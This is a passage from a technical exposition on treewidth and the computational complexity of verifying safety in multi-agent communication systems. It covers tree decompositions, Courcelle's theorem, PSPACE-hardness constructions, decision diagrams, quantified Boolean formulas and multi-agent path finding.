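Thirty agents in a line with ten local states each have 10³⁰ combinations of states, but the algorithm needs to look at only two neighbouring agents at a time. For each local state of the second agent, it first checks whether the first agent has a local state that the rule allows next to it. This takes 10 × 10 = 100 checks, and the algorithm keeps only the ten yes-or-no answers. For each local state of the third agent, it then looks for a compatible local state of the second agent whose answer was "yes", and it continues this way along the line. There are 29 neighbouring pairs, so the search takes 2,900 checks.

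The algorithm also stores a second answer for each local state, which records whether some allowed combination so far includes a bad state. The same pair check updates both answers. After processing the last agent, the algorithm checks whether any of that agent's second answers is "yes".

For the ring of five, it goes through the three bags:

1. In the bag {A, B, E}, it tries all 1,000 combinations of local states and strikes out those that break the rule for A and B or the rule for A and E. For each of the 100 combinations of B and E, it records whether any local state of A is left. It can now forget A, because A talks to nobody else.
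2. In the bag {B, C, E}, it tries 1,000 combinations again. It keeps those that obey the rule for B and C and have a "yes" for B and E from the previous step. Then it forgets B.
3. In the bag {C, D, E}, it checks the remaining two rules and the answers for C and E. If any combination survives with a bad state recorded, the answer to the whole question is "yes".

In a hierarchy, several branches of the tree can meet at one bag. The algorithm processes each branch separately, producing one table per branch, all about the same agents. It then joins the tables by keeping the combinations marked "yes" in every table, and it records a bad state if any branch found one. The join is correct because agents in different branches don't communicate with each other directly, so solutions for different branches fit together as long as they agree on the agents in the shared bag. If the algorithm also records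 which earlier entry led to each "yes", it can trace back through those entries to recover a full combination.

With d local states per agent and treewidth w, each bag has at most d^(w+1) combinations, and a graph with n agents needs at most n bags. The cost is therefore about n · d^(w+1), apart from the time for looking up the rules. For 30 agents with ten local states each, this gives:

| Arrangement of 30 agents | Treewidth | Combinations to check |
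|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, hierarchy, or orchestrator with workers | 1 | 2,900 |
| Ring | 2 | 28,000 |
| Six teams of five, with the leads in a hierarchy | 4 | 600,500 |
| 5-by-6 grid | 5 | 25 million |
| Group chat | 29 | 10³⁰ |

A tree decomposition doesn't help with the group chat, because its only bag contains all 30 agents. In the invoice system with ten workers, each bag has 11 × 11 × 8 = 968 combinations, so the ten bags have 9,680 in total, compared with 130 billion global states.

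The running time grows linearly with the number of agents, but the constant factor can be very large. *On the Complexity of Minimal CNOT Circuit Synthesis* (2026) uses the same method to look for two-layer quantum circuits. Each node has 81 possible values and a bag holds up to five nodes, so a single bag can have 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The running time is still linear because this number doesn't depend on the size of the circuit.

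Probably no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in w for every kind of rule. If agents have q ≥ 3 local states and the only rule is that neighbours must differ, the problem is graph colouring with q colours, and the tables take time q^w times a polynomial. Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*, note that no algorithm can replace q with a smaller base if a hypothesis that survived the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

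Some rules are easier. Greilhuber and colleagues study a version in which breaking a rule incurs a penalty, each agent can have its own list of permitted local states, and the goal is to minimise the total penalty. They show that the base is the size of the largest set of local states on which the rules can express "these two should differ". With ten local states, the base might therefore be no more than three. If the rules can't express a difference between any two local states, the problem takes polynomial time on every communication graph, even a group chat.

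### Courcelle's theorem

The table method works for many other questions, and a theorem Bruno Courcelle published in 1990 covers a large class of them. By this theorem, any graph property expressible in monadic second-order logic can be checked in time f(φ, w) · n, where φ is the formula, w is the treewidth and f is a computable function. Formulas in this logic can use "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", and can refer to single nodes and sets of nodes.

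Bannach and Hecher give the example of 3-colouring, which they express as the existence of three sets of nodes such that every node is in at least one set and no two neighbours are in the same set. The question about a single moment has the same form, with one set of agents for each local state. Its formula would require every agent to be in exactly one set, every pair of neighbours to obey its rule, and some agent to be in a bad state.

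The theorem guarantees that an algorithm exists, but the function f can be too large for the algorithm to be useful. Formulas that switch between "there is" and "for all" cause this problem. Suppose a simple formula needs a table with ten yes-or-no entries, which can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. After a switch, the algorithm may have to record which of these tables can occur, so its new table has 1,024 entries. After another switch, it may need 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, a number with 309 digits. Each switch can add another 2 at the bottom of a tower of exponents.

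Frick and Grohe showed in 2004 that no tower of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas, even on trees, unless P = NP. Short formulas with few switches are much easier to check. Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem*, worked out how much each part of a formula adds to the tower. For a fixed formula with one switch, such as the one for 3-colouring, the running time is only singly exponential in the treewidth.

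Korhonen and his co-authors have improved the theorem in another way. Their algorithm takes f(φ, w) time plus time proportional to the number of nodes and edges, so the huge constant is added once instead of being multiplied by n. It cuts the decomposition into small pieces and looks up the result for each piece in a precomputed table. This is a theoretical gain for very large graphs, but a system of 30 agents is far too small to benefit. For a system of that size, a program written for one particular question, like the one for the line of agents, is the better choice.

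### The hidden cost of shared memory

Treewidth depends only on the graph, while the complexity of verification also depends on how many local states each node has. It's easy to lower the treewidth by merging agents into nodes with more local states. Merging all 30 agents, for example, gives a graph of treewidth 0 whose single node has 10³⁰ local states.

Shared memory causes the same problem in a less obvious way. Many agent systems have a common notebook or database that all the agents read and write. If we draw it as one node, the graph is a star with treewidth 1, like that of an orchestrator with workers. But a memory that stores m yes-or-no facts has 2ᵐ local states, so verification can take much longer. With 30 agents of ten local states each and 20 facts, the method has to check 30 × 10 × 2²⁰ combinations, or about 315 million, which takes about five minutes at a million per second.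 With 40 facts, it takes more than ten years.

When each fact is drawn as a separate node, the treewidth reflects the computation that shared facts add. If every agent uses every fact, the graph for 30 agents and 20 facts has treewidth 20. Each bag contains all 20 facts and one agent, so the total is again 315 million. The separate nodes help only if most facts concern just a few agents. A pipeline in which each fact concerns two neighbouring agents still has a small treewidth, however many facts there are.

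Another approach is to try every possible content of the memory. Once the content is fixed, only the direct links between the agents matter, and these may form a tree. Researchers on Boolean satisfiability call a set of variables a strong backdoor if every way of fixing them leaves an easy formula. With k such variables, there are 2ᵏ easy formulas to solve. Suppose "easy" means that the graph linking variables and clauses has no cycles. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a set can then be found in time linear in the size of the formula and doubly exponential in k. For any treewidth limit above 1, finding the smallest set is W[1]-hard. Either way, the memory can hold only a few relevant facts. A page of plain text is about 16,000 bits, so the modeller has to decide which few facts in it matter for the safety property.

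We could use the same shortcut for a group chat by drawing the channel as a node and connecting each agent only to it, which gives a star. This model is fair if the channel holds only the latest message and there are few kinds of message. If the agents react to the whole conversation, the channel has to store it, and its number of local states becomes enormous.

### Orchestrators that remember, and rules that involve everyone

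The communication graph of an orchestrator and its workers has treewidth 1, however much the orchestrator keeps in memory. In the invoice system, the orchestrator holds at most one correction at a time, so the complexity of verification stays polynomial. But each yes-or-no fact it has to remember about a worker doubles its number of local states. If it tracked which of ten local states each of 30 workers was in, it would need 10³⁰ local states, as many as the combinations we wanted to avoid.

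We can sometimes split up the orchestrator's memory. Each worker gets its own small node, which holds the orchestrator's note about that worker, and a central node records only which worker the orchestrator is dealing with. Each bag then contains the central node, one worker and that worker's note, so the treewidth is 2. This works as long as the orchestrator consults one note at a time.

A decision that depends on all the notes at once, such as "send the report when everyone has finished", needs more care, because the table method counts two agents as neighbours if they appear in the same rule, even if they never exchange a message. A rule that at most one worker may pay at a time therefore links every worker to every other and makes the graph as dense as a group chat. But the algorithm can handle this rule in the same way as the bad states, by carrying a little extra information from bag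 to bag. For each entry, it records whether it has found a paying worker so far and drops any combination with two, which only doubles the size of the table.

Bannach and Hecher describe how translating graph problems directly into Boolean formulas can affect treewidth. For 3-colouring, the treewidth of the formula in their example is at most three times that of the graph. For the dominating set problem, which asks for a small set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in the set, a graph of treewidth 1 can turn into a formula in which every variable is linked to every other. They also give a more careful translation that keeps the treewidth bounded for every problem expressible in monadic second-order logic.

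### Agents that appear during a run

Treewidth describes a fixed graph, but an orchestrator may start new workers when a job turns out to be large. The effect on treewidth depends on which agents the new ones talk to. A new worker that talks only to the agent that created it adds one bag with two members, so a tree remains a tree. A new agent with many contacts raises the treewidth by at most 1, because we can add it to every bag. Ten such agents could raise it by 10, which could multiply the table method's work per bag by 10¹⁰ if each agent has ten local states.

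New links can make verification harder, just as new agents can, and by as much. If an orchestrator gives each of its 30 workers the addresses of all the others, the treewidth can rise from 1 to 30 even though the number of agents stays the same.

If there is a limit on the number of agents, the modeller can include all of them from the start and give each one an extra local state, "not yet created". The graph then needs an edge between any two agents that could ever communicate. Its treewidth may be much higher than that of the graph at any single moment, since the agents can form a line at every moment but change places until every pair has communicated. Without a limit, the model is infinite, and the tables don't apply directly.

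### Finding a good decomposition

The table method needs a tree decomposition. Computing the exact treewidth of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but for a fixed width k, some algorithms run in time linear in the number of nodes, n. Hans Bodlaender published the first one in the 1990s. It finds a decomposition of width k, or shows that none exists, in time 2^O(k³) · n. Korhonen and Lokshtanov (2022), in *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth*, reduced the exponential factor to 2^O(k²), but their running time has a higher power of n. According to *Treewidth Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Number* (2025), it was still a major open question whether 2^O(k) is possible for the exact width.

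An approximate answer takes only 2^O(k) · n time with the algorithm in *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (Korhonen, 2021), which either finds a decomposition of width at most 2k + 1 or determines that the treewidth is greater than k. The algorithm starts with a rough decomposition and repeatedly improves the largest bag. If that bag has more than 2k + 2 nodes and the treewidth is at most k, some small set of nodes splits the bag into smaller ones. If the algorithm finds no such set, the treewidth must be greater than k.

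The constant in the exponent matters here too. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) reduces the exponential factor from about 1782ᵏ to 81ᵏ. For k = 5, the factor drops from about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to about 3.5 × 10⁹.

An approximate decomposition can make verification slower. For a graph of treewidth 2, a decomposition of width 5 would meet Korhonen's guarantee. With ten local states per agent, its largest bags could have a million combinations of states, compared with a thousand at width 2. *Catching Rats in $H$-minor-free Graphs* (2025) cites a proof by Bonnet that even approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always get that close to the optimum unless P = NP.

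Agent systems with a few dozen members are small by the standards of this field, and simple methods often find their exact treewidth. Krone's solver first removes nodes greedily to get an upper bound, then merges neighbouring nodes to get a lower bound, since merging neighbours never raises the treewidth. For the ring of five, both bounds are 2, so the treewidth is 2 and no search is needed. If the bounds differ, the solver looks for places to split the graph safely, such as a node whose removal disconnects it, like the lead of a team. The treewidth of the whole is then the largest treewidth among the parts, so the solver can treat each team separately. It passes only the parts it cannot split to a general-purpose satisfiability solver. On a benchmark of 34 graphs with a ten-minute limit per run, this approach solved more graphs than the satisfiability solver did without splitting.

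## Why a tree-like communication graph is not enough by itself

For thirty agents in a line, the table method needs only 2,900 checks to determine what they can be doing at a single moment. But safety depends on entire runs, and a line of agents can carry out any computation that fits into polynomial memory. So unless P equals PSPACE, the second half of the claim fails even for a graph as simple as a line.

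### A Turing machine spread along a line

The earlier construction of a Turing machine out of agents used separate agents for the head's position and the control state, and both took part in every move. We can remove them if the agents on the line store this information in their local states and pass it along as the head moves.

Suppose a deterministic Turing machine uses p squares on a given input. Put p agents in a line, one for each square. The local state of an agent is either a symbol, such as "a", or a symbol together with a control state, such as "a, head in q", which means that the head is at this square. The system works as follows:

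1. At the start, each agent has the symbol on its square, and the first agent also has the head, in the machine's initial control state.
2. Take the rule "in control state q, on reading a, write b, move right and go to control state r". An agent in "a, head in q" can send the message "head in r" to its right-hand neighbour, and changes to "b" as it does so. If the neighbour was in "c", it changes to "c, head in r".
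3. Rules that move the head left work the same way with the left-hand neighbour.
4. A global state is bad if some agent has the head in the control state "accept".

Only the agent with the head can send a message, and each handshake passes the head to one neighbour, so there is always exactly one head. The machine is deterministic, so at most one move is possible at any moment. After t handshakes, the agents' local states together record the tape contents, head position and control state after t steps of the machine. The system therefore reaches a bad state exactly when the machine accepts.

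A machine with 5 symbols and 20 control states gives agents with 105 local states, 5 without the head and 100 with it. This number doesn't have to grow with the input, because a single fixed Turing machine can solve a PSPACE-complete problem. A longer input makes the line longer but doesn't change any agent's list of moves. So checking safety is PSPACE-hard even if every agent has constant size, at most two contacts and no free choice, the communication graph has treewidth 1, and the property concerns one agent's local state. The result doesn't depend on Kozen's theorem, which needed a dispatcher that could send messages in any order.

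The agents are identical except for their starting states and the two ends of the line. Counting how many identical workers are in each local state doesn't help here, because it matters which square a symbol is on.

Some systems with the same treewidth as this line are much easier to verify. An orchestrator with workers also has treewidth 1, and Malkis's *Reachability in Multithreaded Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads* proves a polynomial bound for threads arranged the same way around a shared memory, provided that the memory and each thread have constant size.

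### Forty agents that count to a trillion

A binary counter shows how long the runs of such a line can be. The version in Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification* (2005), uses agents with three local states: "0", "1" and "carry", which stands for a 0 that has just overflowed. All the agents move at the same time, and each looks only at its left-hand neighbour. If the neighbour is in "carry", an agent in "0" or "carry" goes to "1", and an agent in "1" goes to "carry". Otherwise, an agent in "carry" returns to "0" and the others do not change. The first agent behaves as if it had a neighbour that was always in "carry".

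With three agents that all start at "0", the counter runs like this:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | carry | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | carry | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | carry | 0 |
| 6 | carry | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | carry | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | carry | 1 |
| 10 | carry | 0 | carry |

In general, agent n first reaches "carry" at step 2ⁿ + n − 1. If the bad state is the last agent's "carry", a line of 40 agents first reaches it after 1,099,511,627,815 steps, although the agents have only 120 local states in total. Replaying the run at a million steps per second would take almost 13 days. With 60 agents, it would take more than 36,000 years.

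The run is long even if the agents don't move at the same time. If they pass carries by handshake, one pair at a time, the last of 40 agents first reaches "carry" after 2⁴¹ − 2 moves, or about 2.2 trillion. The carries travel only to the right, so even a pipeline in which no agent replies can need this many steps to reach an error.

A long run can still be easy to analyse. For example, the pattern in the table is enough to predict when the fortieth agent will carry. The line that simulates a Turing machine is harder to analyse because the machine can be any one, and no polynomial-time method works for all of them unless P equals PSPACE.

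### Why the tables grow with the length of the run

Fixing one agent's local state separates the two halves of a line only at a single moment. To separate them over a whole run, we would have to fix everything that agent does, because the two halves can affect each other each time it passes something on. In the 40-agent counter, the first agent produces about 550 billion carries before the last one produces any.

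An agent with ten local states has up to 10^(T+1) possible histories over T steps. A table can hold the 10,000 histories possible over three steps, but not the 10⁴¹ possible over forty.

The same growth appears when we draw a graph with one node for each agent at each step. In model checking, this is called *unrolling* the system. A line of n agents over T steps becomes a graph with n columns and T + 1 rows. An agent's local state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states at the previous step, so each node is linked to the nodes for those states in the previous row. The result is essentially a grid, with treewidth about the smaller of n and T. The table method has to work on this unrolled graph, even though the communication graph still has treewidth 1.

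A sweep through the grid from left to right stores the history of one or two agents at a time, which takes little memory if the run is short. A sweep from top to bottom stores the local states of all the agents at one step, so it amounts to the plain search through global states. For 30 agents, the treewidth is about 5 over five steps and levels off at about 30 for runs of 30 steps or more, where the tree decomposition has no advantage over the plain search.

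Ferrara proves the growth with a line of bits in which each new bit depends on the old bit and its two neighbours. The formula for one step has constant treewidth however long the line is. Unrolling a line of w bits over h + 2 copies produces a graph that contains a w-by-h grid as a minor, meaning that deleting nodes and links and merging neighbours can turn the graph into the grid. Those operations never raise the treewidth, so the graph's treewidth is at least that of the grid. This example isn't a hard verification problem, since each step has only one possible outcome and a computer can simulate a short run directly. It rules out only one method, while the Turing machine construction rules out every polynomial-time method if P and PSPACE differ.

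Courcelle's theorem doesn't avoid the problem. A formula for a run of T steps needs new sets of agents for every step, so the formula and the constant f(φ, w) both grow with T. A short horizon, which keeps the formula small and the grid narrow, is one of the restrictions that can make verification polynomial.

### Decision diagrams that don't stay small

The central study of this question is more than twenty years old. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi (2005), in *Treewidth in Verification*, asked how much a bound on the treewidth of the communication graph helps a model checker. They began with a positive result about binary decision diagrams. If a Boolean formula in clause form has bounded treewidth, it has an ordered decision diagram of polynomial size. ("Ordered" means that every path through the diagram tests the variables in the same order.)

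The argument is similar to the one for the table method. Suppose the bags form a line and have k members each. If the diagram tests the variables in the order in which they leave the bags, the variables tested so far can affect the rest of the formula in at most 2ᵏ different ways, according to *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (2014). Each level of the diagram therefore needs at most 2ᵏ nodes. If the bags form a branching tree instead, we can rearrange them into a line, but this makes them larger by a factor of about log n, where n is the number of variables. Since 2^(k log n) is nᵏ, the diagram still has polynomial size for any fixed k.

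The degree of that polynomial has to grow with the treewidth. *On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (2013) gives formulas with m variables and treewidth at most p whose smallest ordered diagram has size at least proportional to m^(p/4). For treewidth 40 that is m¹⁰, so the positive result is useful only for quite small treewidths.

Small treewidth still helps with the first stage of verification. If the formula describing a system's permitted moves has small treewidth, the model checker can store all of the moves in a small diagram. It then has to find the reachable states one step at a time. A state t can follow the current set if there is a state s in the set and a permitted move from s to t. Before taking the next step, the model checker has to eliminate every bit of s from the formula by existential quantification.

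Removing a variable by quantification can link all the variables that shared a rule with it, just as removing an agent linked its neighbours in the construction of a tree decomposition. Removing the centre of a star with 30 leaves can put all the leaves in one rule, which raises the treewidth from 1 to 29. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi showed that quantification can also destroy the guarantee of a small diagram. Many model checkers avoid quantification by using bounded model checking, which unrolls the system and passes the result to a satisfiability solver. Satisfiability is easy at small treewidth, but unrolling turns a line into a grid, which can have large treewidth, so this approach loses the guarantee too.

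The hardness results in the same work are stronger, because they apply to any algorithm. Reachability remains PSPACE-hard even when every agent has a fixed size and the communication graph has both bounded degree and bounded pathwidth. Bounding pathwidth is stricter than bounding treewidth, because the bags have to form a line instead of a tree, so requiring the graph to be close to a path doesn't remove the hardness.

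The same restrictions don't help with harder questions either. Containment is the question of whether one system can do everything another can, for instance whether a specification allows everything its implementation does. It is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and Ferrara's proof that this remains true under the restrictions uses the line of counting agents again. The Turing machine now has 2ⁿ squares, too many to give each its own agent. Instead, one system contains a master agent that follows a long record of a supposed computation and looks for a mistake. The master stores three neighbouring symbols from one configuration, starts the counter, and waits for the counter to reach 2ⁿ. The master can then compare the symbol in the corresponding place of the next configuration with the one the machine's rules require. It communicates only with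 the first and last agents of the counter, so the communication graph is a ring.

Ferrara, Pan and Vardi concluded that a bound on the treewidth of the communication graph is realistic but that its computational advantages are "rather meager". They considered the bound realistic because physical constraints, such as the layout of a circuit in silicon, often limit which components can be connected. Software agents have no such constraint. A designer can arrange them in a tree, but a network does not by itself prevent them from communicating outside it.

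### Three graphs that could have small treewidth

Some positive results on treewidth in verification concern graphs other than the communication graph, so they do not contradict any of this. A system also has a global state graph, with one node for each global state and an edge for each move. Each agent has its own state graph too, which for an ordinary program is the control-flow graph of its instructions.

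A system's communication graph and its global state graph can have very different treewidths. Suppose two agents each count from 0 to 999 and then stop, without ever communicating. Each agent's own state graph is a path, but their global state graph is a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, because either agent may move next.

| Graph | Treewidth for two independent counters | Treewidth for the line that simulates a Turing machine |
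|---|---|---|
| Communication graph | 0 | 1 |
| Global state graph (reachable part) | 1,000 | at most 2 |
| Each agent's own state graph | 1 | constant |

Obdržálek (2003), in *Fast Mu-calculus Model Checking when Tree-width is Bounded*, showed that checking a formula of the mu-calculus, a very expressive temporal logic, takes time linear in the size of the system if the graph of the system's own states has bounded treewidth. He had single programs in mind, since the control-flow graphs of programs in high-level languages usually have small treewidth. For a group of agents, the size of the system would be the number of global states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the linear bound would still be exponential in the number of agents. Ferrara's thesis contains a smaller gain of the same kind. If the global state graph has |V| nodes and treewidth k, finding all the successors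 of a set of states takes at most about |V|²·k steps, compared with |V|³ in general.

Ferrara, Pan and Vardi saw little reason to expect small treewidth in the global state graphs of real systems, and the two counters show why. Even small treewidth would not keep these graphs small, as the last column of the table shows. The line that simulates a Turing machine has only one possible run, so the reachable part of its global state graph is a path that may end in a loop. Its treewidth is at most 2, but the path can be exponentially long.

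The bound on each agent's own graph appears in *Algorithms for Algebraic Path Properties in Concurrent Systems of Constant Treewidth Components*, by Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues. The paper gives algorithms for analyzing shortest paths and data flow in concurrent programs whose components have control-flow graphs of constant treewidth, as most programs do. This bound is useful for program analysis, but it doesn't prevent state explosion, because combining two paths already gives a grid.

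All three treewidths are small for the line that simulates a Turing machine, so even bounding all of them together leaves reachability PSPACE-hard. (A fourth option is to measure the record of events in a run, as *An MSO Framework for Weak-Memory Verification and Robustness* (2026) does for programs that share memory.)

### Hard questions about short runs and simple rules

The problem remains hard under much simpler and less artificial rules than passing a head back and forth. Suppose the agents' local states are colours, each agent has a list of permitted colours, and neighbours must always have different colours. An agent may change its colour at any time as long as these rules still hold. The question is whether the agents can get from one given colouring to another.

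When the treewidth is bounded, the table method finds a valid colouring in polynomial time. But *Reconfiguration in bounded bandwidth and treedepth* (2014) shows that deciding whether a sequence of changes connects two valid colourings is PSPACE-complete, even if the nodes can be numbered so that the numbers of any two neighbours differ by at most a constant. This condition bounds both the treewidth and the number of contacts per agent.

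The same work gives a similar result for shortest paths. Finding a shortest path between two nodes is easy on any graph, but it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether one shortest path can be turned into another by changing one node at a time, if every path in between must also be a shortest path. This holds even with the restriction on the numbering.

Exponentially long runs aren't the only source of difficulty. Praveen and Lodaya (2011), in *Parameterized complexity results for 1-safe Petri nets*, studied a model in which tokens move between places. A transition takes a token from each of its input places and puts one on each of its output places. In a 1-safe net, no place ever has more than one token. Eight places could represent a worker in the invoice system, one for each local state, with a token on the current one. Praveen and Lodaya built a graph by linking any two places that take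 part in the same transition, and used its pathwidth as the parameter.

They proved that reachability is W[1]-hard for this parameter, and so probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Their proof starts from a satisfiability problem in which the variables fall into k groups and a given number of variables in each group must be true. The net that encodes it works in four stages:

1. For each variable, a transition moves a token to "true" or "false".
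2. In each group, two tokens move along rows of places to count the variables set to true and to false.
3. Another token passes from clause to clause, and can move on only if the variables satisfy the current clause.
4. A final transition puts a token on the target place if every count is right and the last clause has been passed.

The order of the clauses keeps the net narrow. If they appear in the order in which a path decomposition of the formula first covers them, the net has pathwidth at most 3w + 4k + 7, where w is the pathwidth of the formula.

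The line of agents that simulates a Turing machine gives a stronger result than Praveen and Lodaya's in one respect. It also translates into a 1-safe net, with one place for each local state of each agent, and this net has constant pathwidth. Reachability is therefore PSPACE-complete even at a fixed width, which rules out any algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed width, if P ≠ PSPACE. Praveen and Lodaya add that the problem stays hard when the runs are short. Their net sets each variable once and moves the counting tokens in only one direction, so the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the formula.

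Verification can be hard even when the individual agents have no loops. *On the analysis of cooperation and antagonism in networks of communicating processes* (Kanellakis and Smolka, 1985) gives efficient ways to detect blocking and check termination in loosely connected networks, but only for processes whose own state graphs are trees. If the processes have no loops but different paths can lead to the same state, questions about what a process can achieve are NP-complete when the other processes cooperate and PSPACE-complete when they are opponents.

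Requiring each process to be a tree is a demanding condition because it can make the process's description exponentially longer. Consider an agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a row and forgets each one immediately. If the paths can rejoin, it needs 61 local states. As a tree, it needs a separate final state for each of the 2²⁰ sequences of choices, which is more than a million. The description of a tree process already lists all its histories, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of that description can take time exponential in the number of choices.

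### Quantified formulas

Unrolling the 40-agent counter would take a trillion copies of the system, but Savitch's midpoint idea gives a shorter description of the same run. Global state t is reachable from s within 2ⁱ steps if there is a midpoint m such that, for both pairs (s, m) and (m, t), the second state is reachable from the first within 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps. One formula covers both pairs, so each doubling of the number of steps adds only a fixed amount to the description's length. About forty doublings are enough for the counter.

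The result is a quantified Boolean formula, in which "there is" and "for all" can alternate. Such a formula describes a game in which one player tries to make the formula true by choosing values for the "there is" variables, and an opponent chooses the rest. Evaluating these formulas is PSPACE-complete in general. Ordinary satisfiability becomes easy at bounded treewidth, but this doesn't imply that evaluating quantified formulas does too.

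Evaluating a quantified Boolean formula takes polynomial time if its treewidth and number of quantifier alternations are both fixed. But Pan and Vardi (2006) showed in *Fixed-Parameter Hierarchies inside PSPACE* that no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the constant factor unless P = NP. They also proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the treewidth grows as slowly as log* n, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. For n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, log* n is 5.

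*Bounded-width QBF is PSPACE-complete* (Atserias and Oliva, 2013) removed the remaining growth by showing that constant pathwidth is enough for hardness. The proof repeatedly rewrites a formula into a narrower one with the same answer. Each rewriting gives every occurrence of a variable its own copy, so the copies no longer have to share a bag. The new formula must then check that all the copies of a variable agree. The opponent picks any two occurrences, and a left-to-right scan of the formula tracks whether they belong to the same variable and have the same value. The scan needs only the binary digits of the variables' numbers to compare them, so a width of about n becomes about log n. Each rewriting also lengthens the formula by a factor of about log n, which is small enough for the rewriting to be repeated until the width is constant.

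Ordinary treewidth fails here because it ignores the order of the quantifiers (Ganian and Gründel, 2026, *Bilateral Treewidth for QBF*). The best value for one variable can depend on the opponent's earlier choice for another, even if the two never appear in the same clause. Several stricter versions of treewidth take the order into account, and evaluating a quantified formula is fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by them. Ganian and Gründel combine two families of these measures into one that is small for more formulas than either. Their algorithm must be given a suitable tree decomposition along with the formula.

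## Extra restrictions that make verification polynomial

A line of agents can simulate a Turing machine whose head may cross each square an exponential number of times, which makes the agents' histories too long for any table. The table method works again if those histories are kept short by limiting the length of the run, how often each agent contacts others, or the paths through each agent's program. Small treewidth is still necessary, and the resulting polynomial can have a very high degree.

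### A short horizon

Suppose the property only has to hold for T steps, and every agent may make one move in each step. Unrolling the system gives a graph with T + 1 copies of every agent, one for each moment. To get a tree decomposition of this graph, take one for the communication graph and replace each agent in every bag with all of its copies. Any two copies that depend on each other then share a bag, because they belong either to the same agent or to two agents that communicate. A bag of w + 1 agents becomes a bag of (w + 1)(T + 1) copies. For n agents with d local states each, the table method therefore needs about

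n · d^((w+1)(T+1))

checks. For fixed d, w and T, this grows linearly with the number of agents.

Suppose 100 agents are in a line, each has five local states, and the horizon is three steps. Each agent's history is a sequence of four local states, so two neighbours have 5⁸ = 390,625 pairs of histories. The algorithm works down the line as it does for a single moment, but compares histories instead of local states. It needs about 39 million checks for the 99 neighbouring pairs, while the system has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, global states.

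Pairs are enough only if an agent contacts at most one neighbour in each step, and its local state records which neighbour it was and what they exchanged. Two histories are then compatible if they record the same exchanges at the same steps. If an agent's next move could depend on both neighbours at once, all three would have to share a bag, and the line would need 98 × 5¹², or about 24 billion, checks.

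Each additional step multiplies the cost of the pairwise version by 25:

| Steps | Checks | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 million | 39 seconds |
| 4 | 967 million | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 24 billion | 7 hours |
| 6 | 604 billion | 7 days |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 12 years |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7,500 years |

In practice, the tables can be much smaller because the starting state is known and most local states have few moves out of them. An agent with three options at each step, including doing nothing, has 27 possible histories over three steps instead of 625. Verifying the line then takes only 72,171 checks, and verifying it over ten steps takes four days.

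For a small team, plain search is often better than tables of histories. The violation in the invoice system takes six moves. With ten workers, each bag has 968 combinations of local states at a single moment and up to 968⁷, or about 8 × 10²⁰, over the seven moments of the run, while the entire system has only 130 billion global states. Tables of histories help when there are many more agents than steps.

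A check up to a horizon also proves nothing about later steps. The 40-agent counter passes every check covering only the first trillion steps, then reaches its bad state. The method proves safety only for a system that stops after T steps, for instance because its operator cuts off every job at that point.

### The same construction for robots on a map

The calculation for the line is an illustration, but a published theorem about robots uses the construction behind it. In multi-agent path finding, each robot starts at its own node of a map and has its own destination. In each step it can wait or move to a neighbouring node, and no two robots may occupy the same node. The question is whether all the robots can arrive within ℓ steps. This is a reachability question in which the nodes are the communicating machines. A node's local state is the robot standing there, and neighbouring nodes communicate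 by passing robots to each other.

*Exact Algorithms and Lowerbounds for Multiagent Pathfinding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiagent pathfinding remains NP-complete when only the treewidth or only the deadline is small. If robots can't swap places, the problem is NP-complete even on trees in which no node has more than five neighbours. With a deadline of three steps, it is NP-complete on maps that can be drawn without crossings and have at most four neighbours per node, even if swaps are allowed. If swaps are not allowed, a deadline of two steps is enough to make it NP-hard.

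With both limits, an algorithm solves the problem in time (ℓw)^O(ℓw) · n, where w is the treewidth of the map and n is its number of nodes. It puts all the copies of a node in the same bag and then looks for paths through the unrolled map that never meet. Any of the robots might be at a given node, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of robots because each table only records how pieces of paths connect the copies in its bag.

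The result doesn't extend to all densely connected maps. Fioravantes and colleagues also consider cliquewidth, a measure related to treewidth that stays small for some dense graphs, including complete ones. The problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by cliquewidth and the deadline. Limiting the number of robots helps more than limiting cliquewidth. With k robots and a deadline of ℓ steps, the exponential factor is 2^O(kℓ) on any map, though limiting k alone isn't enough.

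That advantage disappears if the robots must also stay in radio contact. *Exact Algorithms for Multiagent Path Finding with Communication Constraints on Tree-Like Structures* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where any two robots must always be able to exchange messages, directly or through other robots. The problem is then W[1]-hard in the number of robots, even with a deadline of three steps and a radio range of one. It is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, deadline and range combined.

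Their proof uses Courcelle's theorem. To encode each robot's destination in the formula, they add a link from its start to its destination, and these long links could make the treewidth large. But if a solution exists, each robot's path runs through a connected series of bags, and adding the two ends of the path to those bags makes them at most three times as large. So the algorithm first measures the treewidth with the links added, and if it is above this limit, there is no solution.

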